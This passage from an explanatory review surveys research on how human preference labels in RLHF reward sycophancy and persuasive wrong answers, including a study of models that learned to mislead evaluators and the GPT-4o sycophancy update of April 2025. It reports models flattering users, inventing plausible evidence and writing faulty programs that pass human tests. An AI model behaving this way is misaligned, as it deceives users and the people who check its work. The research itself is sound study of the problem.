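| Hidden instruction | Answers where crowdworkers reported a factual error | Answers where the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
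| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they reported the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are rough because they cover at most about 60 answers per row, so the confident answers may not have contained more errors than the others. But the crowdworkers clearly missed most of the errors in the confident answers.

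Hosking and colleagues collected scores, so their results don't show whether asking people to compare answers would have helped. Confident answers also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, although people may perceive good answers as more confident. *Style Over Substance* (2025) similarly found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

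### Answers that agree with the reader

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether preference data encourage sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The study used 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a data set in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's views. A regression then estimated how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices.

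No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, but truthfulness also helped. All 23 features together predicted 71% of choices.

They also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote three kinds of reply to a user who believes one: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive text that agrees with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing text above the bare correction 95% of the time. Part of this gap may be due to the agreeing text's extra detail, because the model usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing text. But on the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing text above the explained correction 45% of the time.

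Crowdworkers usually preferred the explained correction too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and did not hold the misconception themselves, so some of them probably chose the agreeing text because it misled them, not because it flattered them. The test was also deliberately hard, since software had picked each agreeing text as the best of 4,096 attempts.

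However, agreeing with a user is often right, and the regression does not separate deserved agreement from flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and grade every answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit agreement). In checks on 299 examples, the model's judgment of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the researchers' majority judgment 92% of the time.

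| Data set | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When two answers differed, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in the first two data sets and 52% in the third, which sampled people from five countries to study their values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate. This conclusion fits Chatbot Arena less well, because when users there made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable answer won 23 points more often than it lost, compared with 14 points for valid factual claims. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable answer to such invalid claims lost slightly more often than it won.

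Sycophancy also has sources other than preference data. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how closely training examples match a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy. Comparisons did not score consistently higher than the example answers that models learn to imitate earlier in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a user's profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Removing sycophantic choices from the comparisons would therefore solve only part of the problem.

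### Training on approval

A small bias in the labels could matter more once a model is trained to exploit it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could look at the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), far more than most people can read in that time. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

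For the questions, the researchers tried a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a specific one trained on people's judgements of such arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled how the students checked the programs.

| Reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
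|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. In the second row, evaluators did worse than chance. They still put in the effort, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs than before. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

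In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the models had little chance of answering correctly. During training, the software cut each passage so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models weren't given the passage at all, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they again cut the passages short and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It no longer fell as the reward rose, though, so the original result also depended on the older model or other details.

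They repeated only the version with the general reward model and didn't rerun the human evaluations. They also found that the software had cut about a third of the programming problems short, but thought this probably didn't explain most of the effect for programming.

The original researchers replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argue that cutting text is common in training software, and that hiding the passage imitates labellers who have no time to check long documents. They still claim that the deception was unintended.

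The human results still show that a model trained only to sound right can produce arguments that fool careful people in a hurry. But the critique removes much of the support for the broader claim that standard training teaches models to do this by default. If a model has the facts and the reward model can check them, the model can earn approval more easily by being right. The danger is greatest for work that labellers can't verify. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds a milder example. Training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language also became more common.

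### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened.

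The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI hasn't published how much each change contributed.

The automatic tests before launch looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive results from users. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good, to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let some users try models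 earlier.

A thumbs-up is a score with two levels. The user rates one answer to her own question, without an alternative beside it that might make the flattery obvious. A hired labeller usually compares two answers to a stranger's question, so the flattery isn't aimed at her. Both differences should make comparisons less likely to reward flattery. But OpenAI's trials with users also recorded side-by-side preferences, and the overall results still favoured the update. OpenAI doesn't report those preferences separately, so the case is evidence against relying on users' immediate approval, whether they express it through scores or comparisons.

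### How well the remedies work

Hiring experts helps most when the answer depends on knowledge. In the research-report data, all the judges were experts, but kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and only 0.35 for the arts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar limit when people classified texts. Experts agreed 93% of the time on texts that language models classified alike, but only 60% of the time on texts the models classified differently. Non-experts' agreement fell by a similar amount.

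In *Whose Gold?* (2026), experts and crowdworkers disagreed on 24% of 2,885 pairs in one data set, yet their choices ranked six models in the same order because averaging over thousands of pairs hid the differences. With ten models, disagreement on this scale would change the order 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues used specialists, and reward models trained on their data beat earlier ones by about 10 percentage points on two tests, but their data were also more plentiful and varied.

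Asking about each quality separately makes the labeller's job clearer. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 67% about which was safer, but only 62% when a single question covered both. A model trained on answers to the single question became more helpful but gained much less in harmlessness. *RMB* (2024) found 86% agreement on harmlessness and 70% on helpfulness, so a combined question can also hide how much labellers agree about one of the qualities. With separate questions, someone still has to decide how much each quality counts.

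However, asking about each quality separately doesn't guarantee that people will judge each one separately. Hosking and colleagues showed some crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, though its facts had not changed. People who had first checked for particular errors gave those errors more weight in their overall scores, which is useful if the list of errors is good. In *Style Over Substance*, scoring each quality separately made language models better judges but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' judgements.

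A written rubric goes further by listing what a good answer must contain. Software learned from the experts' comparisons to write a rubric for each research question, and it picked their preferred report 66% of the time. The paper calls the experts' own 71% agreement a practical upper limit for such software. That limit is too low if some of the disagreement comes from individual mistakes. If each expert were right 83% of the time, software that was always right would match one expert 83% of the time.

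Rubrics can also introduce the bias they are meant to remove. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that might lead an automatic judge to reward flattery. They trained one small model with rubrics that emphasised these values and another with rubrics that played them down. The first model agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the result shows only what a badly chosen rubric can do. Writing a rubric poses much the same problem as writing a reward function.

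Labellers can also get help with checking. Even simple help, such as discussion, can matter. The researchers in the 2020 summarisation project agreed about 95% of the time after discussing their comparisons, although they may have persuaded each other as well as corrected mistakes. Wen and colleagues list more ambitious aids, in which a model splits up the task, writes tests, criticises an answer or debates another model. They note that most studies of these aids had not tried them on errors that look convincing. The students in their own study could run any test they liked, and still misjudged 46% of the trained model's programs.
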